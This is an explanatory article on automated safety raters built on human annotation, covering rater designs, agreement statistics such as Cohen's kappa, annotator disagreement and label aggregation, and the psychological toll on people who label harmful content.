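# Automated evaluation built on human annotation: noise, inaccuracy and annotators' use of AI

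## What is an automated rater built on human labels?

Automated evaluation means scoring an AI system's outputs with a program, called an automated rater, instead of with people. For example, a developer who wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers could run a rater over thousands of its answers instead of paying people to read them. The rater needs a standard, and for most kinds of harm the only one available is what people think, because no formula can determine whether a joke is insulting or a health tip misleading. Developers therefore pay or ask people, called annotators, to label items, for example by marking an output harmful or harmless. They use these labels to build the rater or to check it.

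Automated raters make mistakes, and so do the annotators whose labels they are built on. Some annotators also use chatbots to do the work, so some of the labels treated as human judgement may come from AI.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Google DeepMind, describes automated annotation as increasingly common but usually calibrated against human annotation, which developers treat as the truth for most areas of risk. Some tests don't need human opinions. For example, a program can test whether a model leaks private data by looking for memorised text.

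### From outputs to a score

In many safety evaluations, the evaluator picks a target such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, and measures it. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 200 safety evaluations, calls this kind "directed". Here the target is the harmful-output rate, the share of a model's outputs that are harmful.

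The evaluator first sends the model a set of prompts and stores the outputs to be judged. The choice of prompts limits what the final number can mean, since a model that gives harmful answers to 10% of hostile prompts may give them far less often in ordinary use.

Written guidelines come next, and tell annotators what counts as harmful. They may be a short list of rules or a company's whole content policy. They also fix the form of the answer, which in most labelling work is a bounded response, meaning a choice from fixed options or a point on a scale. Small decisions at this stage can change the labels a good deal. In *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), crowd workers rated computer-written sentences for naturalness and overall quality. When workers gave both ratings in one task on a six-point scale, the two correlated at 0.54. When they rated the same sentences in separate tasks,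 the correlation was −0.01.

Annotators then label the outputs. Developers often recruit them through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Specialists, such as doctors for medical answers, are harder to find. Some of what annotators read is unpleasant or disturbing, which is one reason to automate the work.

Several annotators usually label the same output, and the evaluator has to combine their answers into one label. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If two annotators mark an answer harmful and a third marks it harmless, the dataset records "harmful". The merged labels no longer show the disagreement, and they become the reference labels, meaning the human labels that later users of the data treat as correct. Weidinger and colleagues report criticisms that merging makes models look better than they will turn out to be and can erase the views of minority annotators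 on sensitive topics.

The developer trains the rater on the reference labels or writes instructions for it. The developer then tests the rater on a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the rater have labelled, and compares the two sets of labels to estimate the rater's errors. The calibration sample should contain no outputs from the training data, because a rater can do well on examples it has seen and badly on everything else. If the rater does well enough, it labels new outputs, perhaps hundreds of thousands, most of which no person reads. The share it flags becomes the reported score.

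### Classifiers, reward models and LLM judges

Three designs are common, and they use human labels differently.

A fine-tuned classifier is the most direct kind of automated rater. The developer takes a model that already handles language and adjusts its weights until its predictions on labelled outputs match the reference labels. For a new output, the classifier returns a probability of harm, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags an output. At 0.5, it flags every output it scores as more likely harmful than not. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also raises more false alarms.

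A reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to get higher scores than rejected ones. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Developers mostly use reward models to train other models, but the scores can also be used for evaluation. The scores have no natural zero, so a score of 2.3 can't show whether an answer is harmful until someone has compared scores with harmful-or-harmless labels and picked a cut-off.

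An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) given written instructions for rating outputs. It may need no further training. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper critical of the practice, describes several ways to set one up. A judge can score one output at a time, compare two, or rank a list. It can work with or without a reference answer, and it can return an explanation with its verdict. Some evaluators combine several judges into a "jury" or keep a person involved.

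The appeal of an LLM judge is that changing the definition of harm only requires rewriting a prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labels and another round of training. But the judge is the same type of model as the systems it evaluates, and Weidinger and colleagues warned that without grounding in human evaluation, it could amplify harmful behaviour that models exhibit but cannot identify.

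Developers usually provide that grounding by running the judge on a dataset that already has human ratings and reporting how closely the two correlate. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may themselves be unsound, and that judges and annotators often do different tasks. Their example is SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later papers that tested LLM judges against those ratings had the judge score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some dropped or replaced the original definition of fluency. A low correlation could then come from a bad judge or from the difference in tasks, and it's hard to tell which.

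### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. An automated rater labels all 1,000. It flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

| | Rater flags | Rater passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the rater flags, here 90 / 100 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it passes, here 855 / 900 = 0.95. The rater labels 90 + 855 = 945 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, so its agreement with the truth is 94.5%.

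(In practice nobody has the truth. Evaluators compute these figures against reference labels and hope that the two are close.)

A program that passed every output without checking it would score 90% here, because 90% of the outputs are harmless, so an agreement of 94.5% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this. It measures how much better than chance two labellers agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

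The calculation needs the agreement to expect by chance, which *Beyond kappa*, a paper on diagnostic agreement, defines as the probability of a match if the two sets of labels were independent. The rater flags 13.5% of outputs. If it handed out those flags at random, it would hit 13.5% of the 100 harmful outputs, which is 13.5 matches. It would also pass 86.5% of the 900 harmless ones, which is 778.5 matches. That makes 792 matches in 1,000, or 79.2%, from luck alone. Kappa divides the improvement over luck by the largest improvement possible:

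κ = (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.153 / 0.208 ≈ 0.74

Agreement looks better than kappa because chance alone would produce most of the matches. Kappa counts only the 208 matches that chance would not produce, and the rater gets 153 of them. The program that passes everything has expected and actual agreement of 90%, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa has a problem of its own, which is that it depends heavily on how common harm is. Keep the rater exactly as it is, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, and change only the number of harmful outputs:

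| Harmful outputs per 1,000 | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 0.25 |

Agreement between labellers can rise while kappa falls sharply. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome is very common or one labeller strongly favours one answer. The paradox matters for safety work because harmful outputs are often rare.

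How much this counts against kappa is disputed. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarises critics who say the formula unrealistically assumes that labellers always guess. Two careful labellers who both pass nearly everything may do so because nearly everything is harmless, yet kappa attributes most of their agreement to chance. But the bottom row of the table does show a real weakness, because only 9 of the roughly 58 outputs that the rater flags there are harmful. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this dispute because, in this example, they stay fixed as the mix of outputs changes. If an evaluator publishes only one agreement figure, readers cannot recover either of them.

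### The claim that automation adds noise

In an appendix on evaluation methods, Weidinger and colleagues argue that researchers can use human annotations to build automated benchmarks that simulate human ratings on new outputs. This saves labour and time and exposes fewer people to harmful material. But such tests "introduce additional noise", because they often fail to represent human judgements accurately and are "inevitably less accurate". They add that annotators who use AI for labelling can make these problems worse.

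If human labels are the standard, an automated rater can, more or less by definition, at best match them, because every departure counts as an error. But the standard is normally a label merged from several annotators, and a rater could match the majority of a panel more often than a typical member of that panel does. Whether raters do so is an empirical question.

Chehbouni and colleagues, drawing on measurement theory from the social sciences, distinguish random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, from systematic error, which pushes results in a particular direction. The word "noise" suggests random error, which averages out over many outputs, but an automated rater can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The rater in the worked example might flag the same 45 harmless outputs on every run.

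Weidinger and colleagues cited three studies as evidence that automated tests are inaccurate. All three date from before LLM judges were common, and none tested a rater built on human labels.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) examines metrics that score a chatbot's reply by comparing it with a single reply that a person wrote. The best known, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases that the two replies share. This works badly in conversation, where many different replies can be fine. If someone suggests seeing a movie, the person's reply might be a refusal and the chatbot's an enthusiastic yes. The chatbot's reply would then get a BLEU score of zero because the two share no words.

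Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, dropped two who agreed poorly with the rest, and compared the ratings with the metrics. On Twitter conversations, the best metric reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a statistically significant correlation. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets. This is strong evidence against word-matching, but none of these metrics had learned from human ratings. Liu and colleagues proposed a model that would do so as a possible remedy, though they acknowledged that building one might be as hard as building a good chatbot.

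van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, looked for a reason why metrics of this kind fail. They wrote Chinese image descriptions that each contained one wrong character, so that a metric based on textual similarity would penalise them all equally. The 61 participants did not. On a scale from 0 to 100 they gave an average of 50.6 to descriptions with the wrong age, 45.9 for the wrong type of clothing, 41.0 for the wrong gender and 36.5 for the wrong clothing colour. The study shows that human raters weigh kinds of error that such metrics cannot tell apart. It also leaves open which side should give way: van Miltenburg and colleagues note that if quality is something beyond people's reactions, their result could equally mean that human ratings are biased against certain errors. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large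 Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, have since extended the experiment to LLM judges, both with and without the image.

The remaining citation, *RankME*, studies only human ratings of naturalness and quality. It mainly finds that better task design makes annotators more consistent. When each criterion was rated in a separate task, a measure of agreement on naturalness rose from 0.12 to 0.42 if workers rated sentences relative to one another on an open-ended scale instead of a fixed six-point scale. This is only indirectly relevant to automated raters, because inconsistent labels are poor material for building one.

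Weidinger and colleagues based their claim about annotators' use of AI on a 2023 study by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, whose title limits it to "text production tasks". Workers may gain less from a chatbot when they only have to click one of two or five labels than when they have to write text. The claim was therefore plausible when Weidinger and colleagues made it, but the studies they relied on did not establish it for raters built on human labels.

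### Where the human labels enter

Human labels enter the pipeline in two places, training and checking, and a bad label does different damage in each.

Training labels shape how the rater scores outputs. If annotators mark harmless sarcasm as harmful, a classifier trained on their labels will tend to flag sarcasm in every output it scores. A reward model learns its annotators' preferences in the same way. An LLM judge with no further training learns from human labels only if the developer puts labelled examples in its instructions.

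Labels used to check a rater affect the evaluator's estimate of its accuracy, not the rater itself. Suppose the rater correctly flags a veiled threat that the annotators took for a joke. In the calibration sample, this counts as a false alarm, so the rater's specificity looks worse than it is. Now suppose the annotators who supplied the training labels also misread such threats, and the rater learned to pass them. The rater then agrees with the reference label, and the missed threat counts as a success.

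## How much harmful reading does automation spare people?

Weidinger and colleagues say one benefit of automated evaluation is that fewer people have to read harmful material. The size of this benefit depends on how the reading affects annotators and how much of it remains once an automated rater is running. Fairly good evidence shows that the reading can hurt people, although most of it comes from social media content moderators rather than people who label AI outputs. The amount of reading that remains can largely be calculated, and under some plausible assumptions, building a rater requires more harmful reading than it saves.

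### What the reading does to people

One of the best-documented cases of harm comes from building an automated rater. In late 2021 OpenAI wanted to train a classifier to detect sexual abuse, hate speech and violence in text. It sent tens of thousands of passages for labelling to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

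Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers. Three workers told him that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions after reading a particular passage. They were entitled to counselling but called the sessions rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Interviews with four people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't show how common such harm was among the rest.

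Surveys give a better idea of how common distress is among moderators. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company with a ten-item questionnaire about anxiety, depression and similar problems over the past week, scored from 0 to 40. About 24% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, and 34% scored at least 13, a level associated with clinical depression. Earlier online surveys had found 35% and 48%, but they were open to anyone who came across them, so distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer.

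Distress was also higher among moderators with more exposure, mainly those who saw distressing content daily. They scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it even less often, so the two less exposed groups scored almost the same. If the reading causes the difference, most of the harm comes from daily exposure.

Harmful content may not cause all of the moderators' distress. Spence and DeMarco surveyed them only once and asked how often they saw content they *found* distressing, so someone who was already struggling might report seeing more of it. The survey also had no comparison group from other jobs. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said the change had improved their wellbeing.

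The evidence is thinner for people who label AI outputs. In *Just a strange pic*, a Google study, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate about 50 AI-generated images each, from a set of 1,000 made with deliberately adversarial prompts. Fear came up more than any other emotion in their 5,372 optional comments, with 233 mentions. One person wrote that an image "gave me the chills". These were immediate reactions, and Wang and colleagues did not follow anyone up. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the labour rights group Equidem interviewed data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines and reported much worse effects, including suicidal thoughts. Its 116 participants included people who worked for social media companies as well as for AI developers.

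Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful answers, have to produce harmful material as well as read it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a 2025 report on US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity. In it, a former red-teamer describes having two hours to make a model fail and earning nothing if it didn't. Paying only for success gives people a reason to continue when they would rather stop.

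In January 2025, contract workers filed a class action in California against Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, and two other firms. They alleged severe psychological harm and said that the firms had failed to disclose how disturbing the content was (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it always warns workers about such content, lets them stop a task and runs an anonymous support hotline.

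People who moderated Facebook through Sama in Kenya have been in court with Meta since 2023. In June of that year a judge ordered Meta and Sama to provide psychiatric and psychological care while the case ran (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*). In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators (Ground News, 2026, *Kenya*). The disputes also concern dismissals and other labour rights, so a win for the workers is weak evidence of how often the reading itself does harm.

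### How much reading remains

Suppose a developer wants three annotators to label each of 100,000 outputs, 10% of which are harmful. If people do all the labeling, they read each of the 10,000 harmful outputs three times, for a total of 30,000 harmful readings.

Now suppose the developer builds a rater from 6,000 human-labelled outputs, including those used to check it. Developers often add harmful examples to such sets, because a classifier learns little about harm from a set with hardly any. If half of the 6,000 are harmful and three annotators read each output, there are 9,000 harmful readings, 70% fewer than without the rater. When the next model version arrives, the developer may only need to check that the rater still works. Relabelling 1,000 outputs, half of them harmful, takes another 1,500 harmful readings, a 95% reduction for that round.

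How long the savings last depends on how often the developer needs people to label new examples. If the developer rewrites its policy on dieting advice, for example, the old labels follow a definition that no longer applies. A new model may also fail in ways that the old examples don't cover. The table shows twelve rounds of evaluation with 100,000 outputs each.

| Approach over twelve rounds | Harmful readings | Share of the all-human total |
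| --- | --- | --- |
| People label everything | 360,000 | 100% |
| One build, then eleven small checks | 25,500 | 7% |
| A rebuild every third round, small checks in between | 48,000 | 13% |
| A rebuild every round | 108,000 | 30% |

Most policy changes affect only some of the labels, so a real developer would probably fall between the extremes. An LLM judge used without further training may need human labels only for checking, but a policy change makes those labels outdated too.

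These figures overstate the benefit of automation, because they assume that people would otherwise have labelled all 100,000 outputs. With 10% of outputs harmful and three annotators per output, human labelling takes an average of 0.3 harmful readings per output, so a rater that took 9,000 harmful readings to build only reduces the total after 30,000 outputs. If the developer just wants one overall harmful-output rate, people could label a random sample of 2,000 outputs instead. That takes 600 harmful readings, a fifteenth of the number needed to build the rater, and gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points if the labels are right.

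Automation compares worse when harm is rare. If only 1% of the 100,000 outputs are harmful, having people label everything involves 3,000 harmful readings. Labeling the enriched set still involves 9,000, so using the automated rater triples people's exposure.

An automated rater saves the most reading when a developer needs labels for a very large number of outputs, for example to compare dozens of model versions on many kinds of harm. OpenAI built its classifier for a different purpose, to catch toxic text in ChatGPT before users saw it, and nobody would have paid annotators to read all of those conversations. The classifier spared users some harmful reading but increased the amount that workers at Sama did.

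The count omits some further reading. Developers may send people the outputs that a rater scores with the least confidence. If these make up 2% of the 100,000, half of them are harmful, and three annotators read each one, that adds 3,000 harmful readings per round, twice as many as the small check. Senior staff also reread passages to check the labels, as Sama's quality analysts did, and someone has to find or write the harmful examples.

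Three annotators per output may also be too few for a developer who wants labels that reflect many viewpoints. Wang and colleagues collected about 32 ratings per image, or roughly 32,000 in total, to capture the views of people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. At that rate, the 3,000 harmful outputs in the rater's training and checking set would require 96,000 harmful readings, more than three times the number in the original all-human plan.

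The savings in money and time are clearer. People would have to label 300,000 items for the full evaluation but only 18,000 to build the rater, a cut of 94%. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. At 200 passages per nine-hour shift, that comes to about 56 cents a passage, or roughly $169,000 for the full evaluation and $10,000 for the rater's labels. Three dozen workers would need about 42 working days for the first job and two and a half for the second. At Sama's figure of 70 passages per shift, these costs and times would be almost three times as high. Running the rater costs extra, but it can work through the remaining outputs at any hour.

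Harmful reading falls by less than total reading because harmful passages make up a much larger share of the enriched set. An annotator who labels 200 passages per shift would read about 20 harmful ones in the full evaluation and 100 with the enriched set. There are far fewer shifts with the enriched set, but each is much worse, and this doesn't show in averages across the whole project.

### Protecting the people who still read

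Employers can try to make harmful reading less damaging or limit how much of it each person does, but many do neither. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. Another 22% had access to remote therapy, 11% had paid "wellness time", and 1% had a cap on the time they spent on sensitive content. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may be overrepresented.

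The evidence for counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing service were no less distressed than those who didn't, though they had somewhat fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. This comparison could hide a benefit if the people who feel worst are more likely to seek help. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, whether or not they used the service. An employer who wants counselling to work should probably make sure that managers can't find out what workers say in it.

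Training people to cope has shown no clear benefit so far. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that gave them paid time for resilience sessions. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of the job and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout and resilience got slightly worse. The steady stress scores are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and only 131 people answered the last survey. Some of the others may have quit because of the work. TaskUs also screens job applicants for psychological risk and employs all of the study's authors.

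Blurring images or showing them in greyscale did not protect viewers' mood in two experiments reported in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 309 online participants were randomly assigned to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, blurred, or in greyscale. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and neither blurring nor greyscale reduced unwanted memories of the images. In the second, 365 participants chose the format themselves. Most preferred the originals, and choosing a softened version didn't protect people's mood either.

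A session of about half an hour can't show the effects of months of such work. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial with working moderators, in which two weeks of greyscale images raised positive feelings while blurring lowered them. Neither changed negative feelings. Moderators also complain that these tools make accurate decisions harder, so blurring images may make an evaluator's labels worse while doing little to protect annotators. Text has no obvious equivalent, because an annotator can't judge a paragraph without reading it.

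The case for rotation and limits on hours is more indirect. Since distress was concentrated among moderators with daily exposure, it seems sensible to expose each person to harmful material on fewer days. But this might not help if the daily group was more distressed for other reasons. Rotation can also reduce workers' pay. Sama paid its OpenAI team a bonus of around $70 a month for explicit content, on top of a basic salary of about $170 for the most junior workers. Those workers would lose more than a quarter of their pay if they were rotated off that work and the bonus wasn't replaced. A technical writer whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed suggested a limit of six months to a year on such roles, followed by a transfer at equivalent pay.

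The right to refuse has a similar problem. Most of the US workers said they could opt out of sensitive content or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign a consent form for such content. One worker said that opting out might leave them with no tasks.

### Fewer readers, and harder to see

A critic could accept that automation reduces total exposure but object, with some justification, that it leaves the worst material to a small group that the public never hears about. Lewitzka and colleagues note that software already removes most banned content from social media, yet human moderators still assess roughly 700 to 2,000 of the more difficult violations a day. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that the company is shrinking its human workforce further. Those who remain may not be free to talk about their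 work. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, found that non-disclosure agreements routinely prevent data workers from reporting harm. Some may not know what they are contributing to. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) describes moderators who viewed terrible material for years without being told that they were doing it to train AI.

However, secrecy and outsourcing are not specific to automation. A developer who had people label every output could use the same contractors and agreements, and would need many more labellers. A small group should also be easier to look after. In the example above, automation cuts the labelling bill by about $159,000. Halving the passages per shift for the people who label the training and checking set would reduce the harmful passages they read from 100 to 50 a shift, and would add back only about $10,000.

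Developers decide whether to spend the money this way, and the US survey suggests that many of their contractors don't. The objection is therefore a good reason to count how often each person reads harmful text, as well as the total, but a weaker reason to keep people reading everything.

The workers may not feel spared. When Sama ended its OpenAI contracts early, it told the team that it didn't want to expose them to such content again. One worker told Perrigo the team had answered that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs.

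## How reliable are the human labels?

Annotators who label the same output often disagree. They may be careless, they may read vague guidelines differently, or they may hold different views about what is harmful. An organiser can reduce carelessness and clarify the guidelines, but when people hold different views, there may be no correct label.

### Why annotators disagree

Human labels can still be wrong after a quality check. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes labels that recorded whether machine-learning papers included particular kinds of annotation. People had already checked these labels, but when the researchers rechecked 100 of them using outputs from the language model GPT-4.1 mini, they found that 26% were wrong. Annotators often recorded human-written annotations as model-generated. The questions had factual answers, so differences of opinion can't explain many of these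 errors.

Careless answers can also distort comparisons between models. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) studied open leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank models by the preferences of website visitors. If 10% of the votes come from people who don't care about the answers, or who want to promote a particular model, a model's ranking can change by up to five places.

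Vague rules also seem to lower agreement. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) cites an earlier project whose annotators judged whether outputs broke rules about harm. For a general harm rule, their agreement was 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that allows for more than two annotators and for missing labels. For a set of specific harm rules, it was 0.53, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

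However, an organiser can push agreement too far. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

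Kraus and Kroll suggest deciding first how subjective the question is. Counting how often the name Susan appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Identifying sexist language draws on people's experiences and beliefs, and in such cases Kraus and Kroll want organisers to keep the disagreement and study it. Most judgements of harm are closer to the sexist-language case. But people also get tired and misread things in subjective tasks, so an organiser can't treat every odd answer as a sincere opinion. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and asking whether clearer instructions would settle the disagreements that turn up.

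### What a majority label hides

Most datasets have too few labels per output to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US each rate the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. Each person answered 16 questions per reply about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made that person's overall rating unsafe.

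Deciding whose ratings to keep took some judgement. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 people for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, reused the data and dropped only 11, all of whom had disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. That left 112 people from ten groups defined by race and gender. Someone who marks nearly everything unsafe may be careless or very strict, and researchers can't tell which from the labels alone.

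These are five of the conversations, with the share of the 112 annotators who rated the reply unsafe:

| The chatbot's last reply | Rated unsafe | Majority label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to explain why it was a Republican | 8% | Safe |
| Asked what the Holocaust was, after the user had dismissed it | 46% | Safe |
| Could not find a good joke about white people and asked the user for one | 47% | Safe |
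| Recommended tea for a cough | 63% | Unsafe |
| Gave its opinion that marriage between siblings wasn't incest | 78% | Unsafe |

The majority label is "safe" for both the Republican and Holocaust replies, although 9 annotators objected to the Republican reply and 51 to the Holocaust reply. If an automated rater flags the Holocaust reply, the evaluator counts that as a false alarm, even though nearly half of the annotators flagged it too.

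If 46% of people find a reply unsafe, a typical panel of three randomly chosen annotators will produce a majority for "unsafe" about 43% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. For the Republican reply, the chance of an "unsafe" majority is about 2%. The dataset would record one firm label in both cases.

The label also depends on who is on the panel. Movva and colleagues cite an analysis of DICES in which white men were more likely than other annotators to rate conversations safe. Professional background seems to matter even more. Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. These experts also write rating guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the crowd didn't know, or they may be stricter.

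Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from annotators' errors and poor task design. The conversations they studied were also meant to be provocative, so people would probably agree more about a random sample of a chatbot's everyday answers.

### Combining several labels into one

Majority voting works well against independent errors. If three annotators each label 90% of outputs correctly and their errors are independent, the majority label is correct about 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help when annotators make the same error, for example because none of them recognises a coded insult. It also gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one.

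Other methods try to estimate how reliable each annotator is. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic version, which needs no answer key. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. It then recalculates the probability that each output is harmful, giving more weight to annotators who look reliable. It uses these probabilities to update the reliability estimates, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

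Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, on harmful and harmless outputs alike. The good annotator marks an output harmful and the other two mark it harmless. A majority vote gives "harmless". The weighted method multiplies the odds implied by each answer:

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 8.4

The method also takes account of how common harm is. If half of all outputs are harmful, odds of 8.4 to 1 mean an 89% probability that this one is. If only 10% are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same three answers give a probability of 48%.

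Dawid and Skene's model handles careless annotators well, but it assumes that every output has one true label and that annotators err independently. Suppose a tenth of the annotators belong to a group that recognises a particular slur, and they flag it every time while everyone else passes it. The model treats these flags as false alarms and gives less weight to the group's other flags as well. A majority vote would also ignore their flags on the slur, but it wouldn't reduce the weight of their other flags.

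Reliability estimates also need enough labels from each person. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) compared several ways of combining labels, including a weighting algorithm by Karger. The algorithm tended to assign low reliability to most annotators and high reliability only to the few who had done most of the labeling.

Some organisers have annotators discuss their disagreements or ask another person to break ties. Others drop the outputs that people disagree about, which makes the remaining labels cleaner but also makes the test easier, because the automated rater is never tested on borderline cases. The simplest way to preserve both the borderline cases and the record of disagreement is to keep every annotator's answer. An evaluator can then report that 46% of annotators found a reply unsafe, though someone still has to decide what percentage is too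 high.

### How many annotators are enough?

Around ten annotators may be enough for a stable label. In the sarcasm study, ten annotators came close to 90% accuracy on 400 ambiguous cases, and adding 15 more improved accuracy only a little. Accuracy here meant agreement with the labels that Karger's algorithm produced from all 25 annotators, so it measures stability more than truth. A few utterances stayed ambiguous even with 30 annotators.

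Comparing two models is harder. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran simulations based on real ratings of offensive and toxic posts. They generated ratings for a human panel and for two imaginary models, one whose ratings followed the same pattern as the panel's and one with some distortion added. They then checked whether an evaluation would show that the distorted model was worse, with a p-value below 0.05. (This means that a difference as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.)

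With 1,000 items, the evaluation needed at least 25 ratings per item, compared with the usual three to five, when it scored models by the average gap between their mean rating and the panel's. For a fixed total number of ratings, it was often better to use fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings for each. When the evaluation counted how many items each model won, it was better to use more items with fewer ratings each.

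In practice, the same people rate many items, and a strict annotator is strict on all of them. Five annotators who each rate 100 outputs produce 500 labels, but those labels reflect only five people's standards. Homan and colleagues left this out by treating every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore kept track of who had rated what. They repeatedly drew random samples of both conversations and annotators from DICES, and made one simulated model worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses.

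Ignoring which annotator gave each rating made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 5,000 DICES ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored the annotators' identities and 0.045 when it kept track of them. The effect was larger for social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy there rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation kept the batches together.

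No single number of annotators per item was best. Pandita and colleagues calculated accuracy from the most common label for each item. For that measure, the best use of 5,000 DICES ratings was to have 40 annotators rate each of 125 conversations. For the social media comments, it was best to collect one rating on each of 2,500 comments. Measures that used the full spread of answers usually needed far fewer ratings than those that used only the most common answer. When only 20% of the weaker model's responses were changed, even 50,000 DICES ratings were not enough to establish a difference in accuracy, but 2,500 were enough for a measure that used the full spread.

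These simulations probably underestimate how many different conversations an evaluator needs. They spread the weaker model's faults evenly, whereas a real model may do well on most topics and badly on medical advice. A test with few conversations could miss that weakness. The case for keeping individual answers and anonymous annotator IDs is stronger, because nobody can run this kind of check without them.

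### How random label errors affect a rater's score

Label errors also make an automated rater look worse than it is. The rater in the worked example labels 945 of 1,000 outputs correctly. Now suppose that 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random. The rater agrees with the reference label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.945 × 0.95 + 0.055 × 0.05 ≈ 0.90

So a rater that is right on 94.5% of outputs appears to be right on only about 90%. Sensitivity suffers much more:

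| | Against the truth | Against labels with 5% errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 94.5% | 90% |
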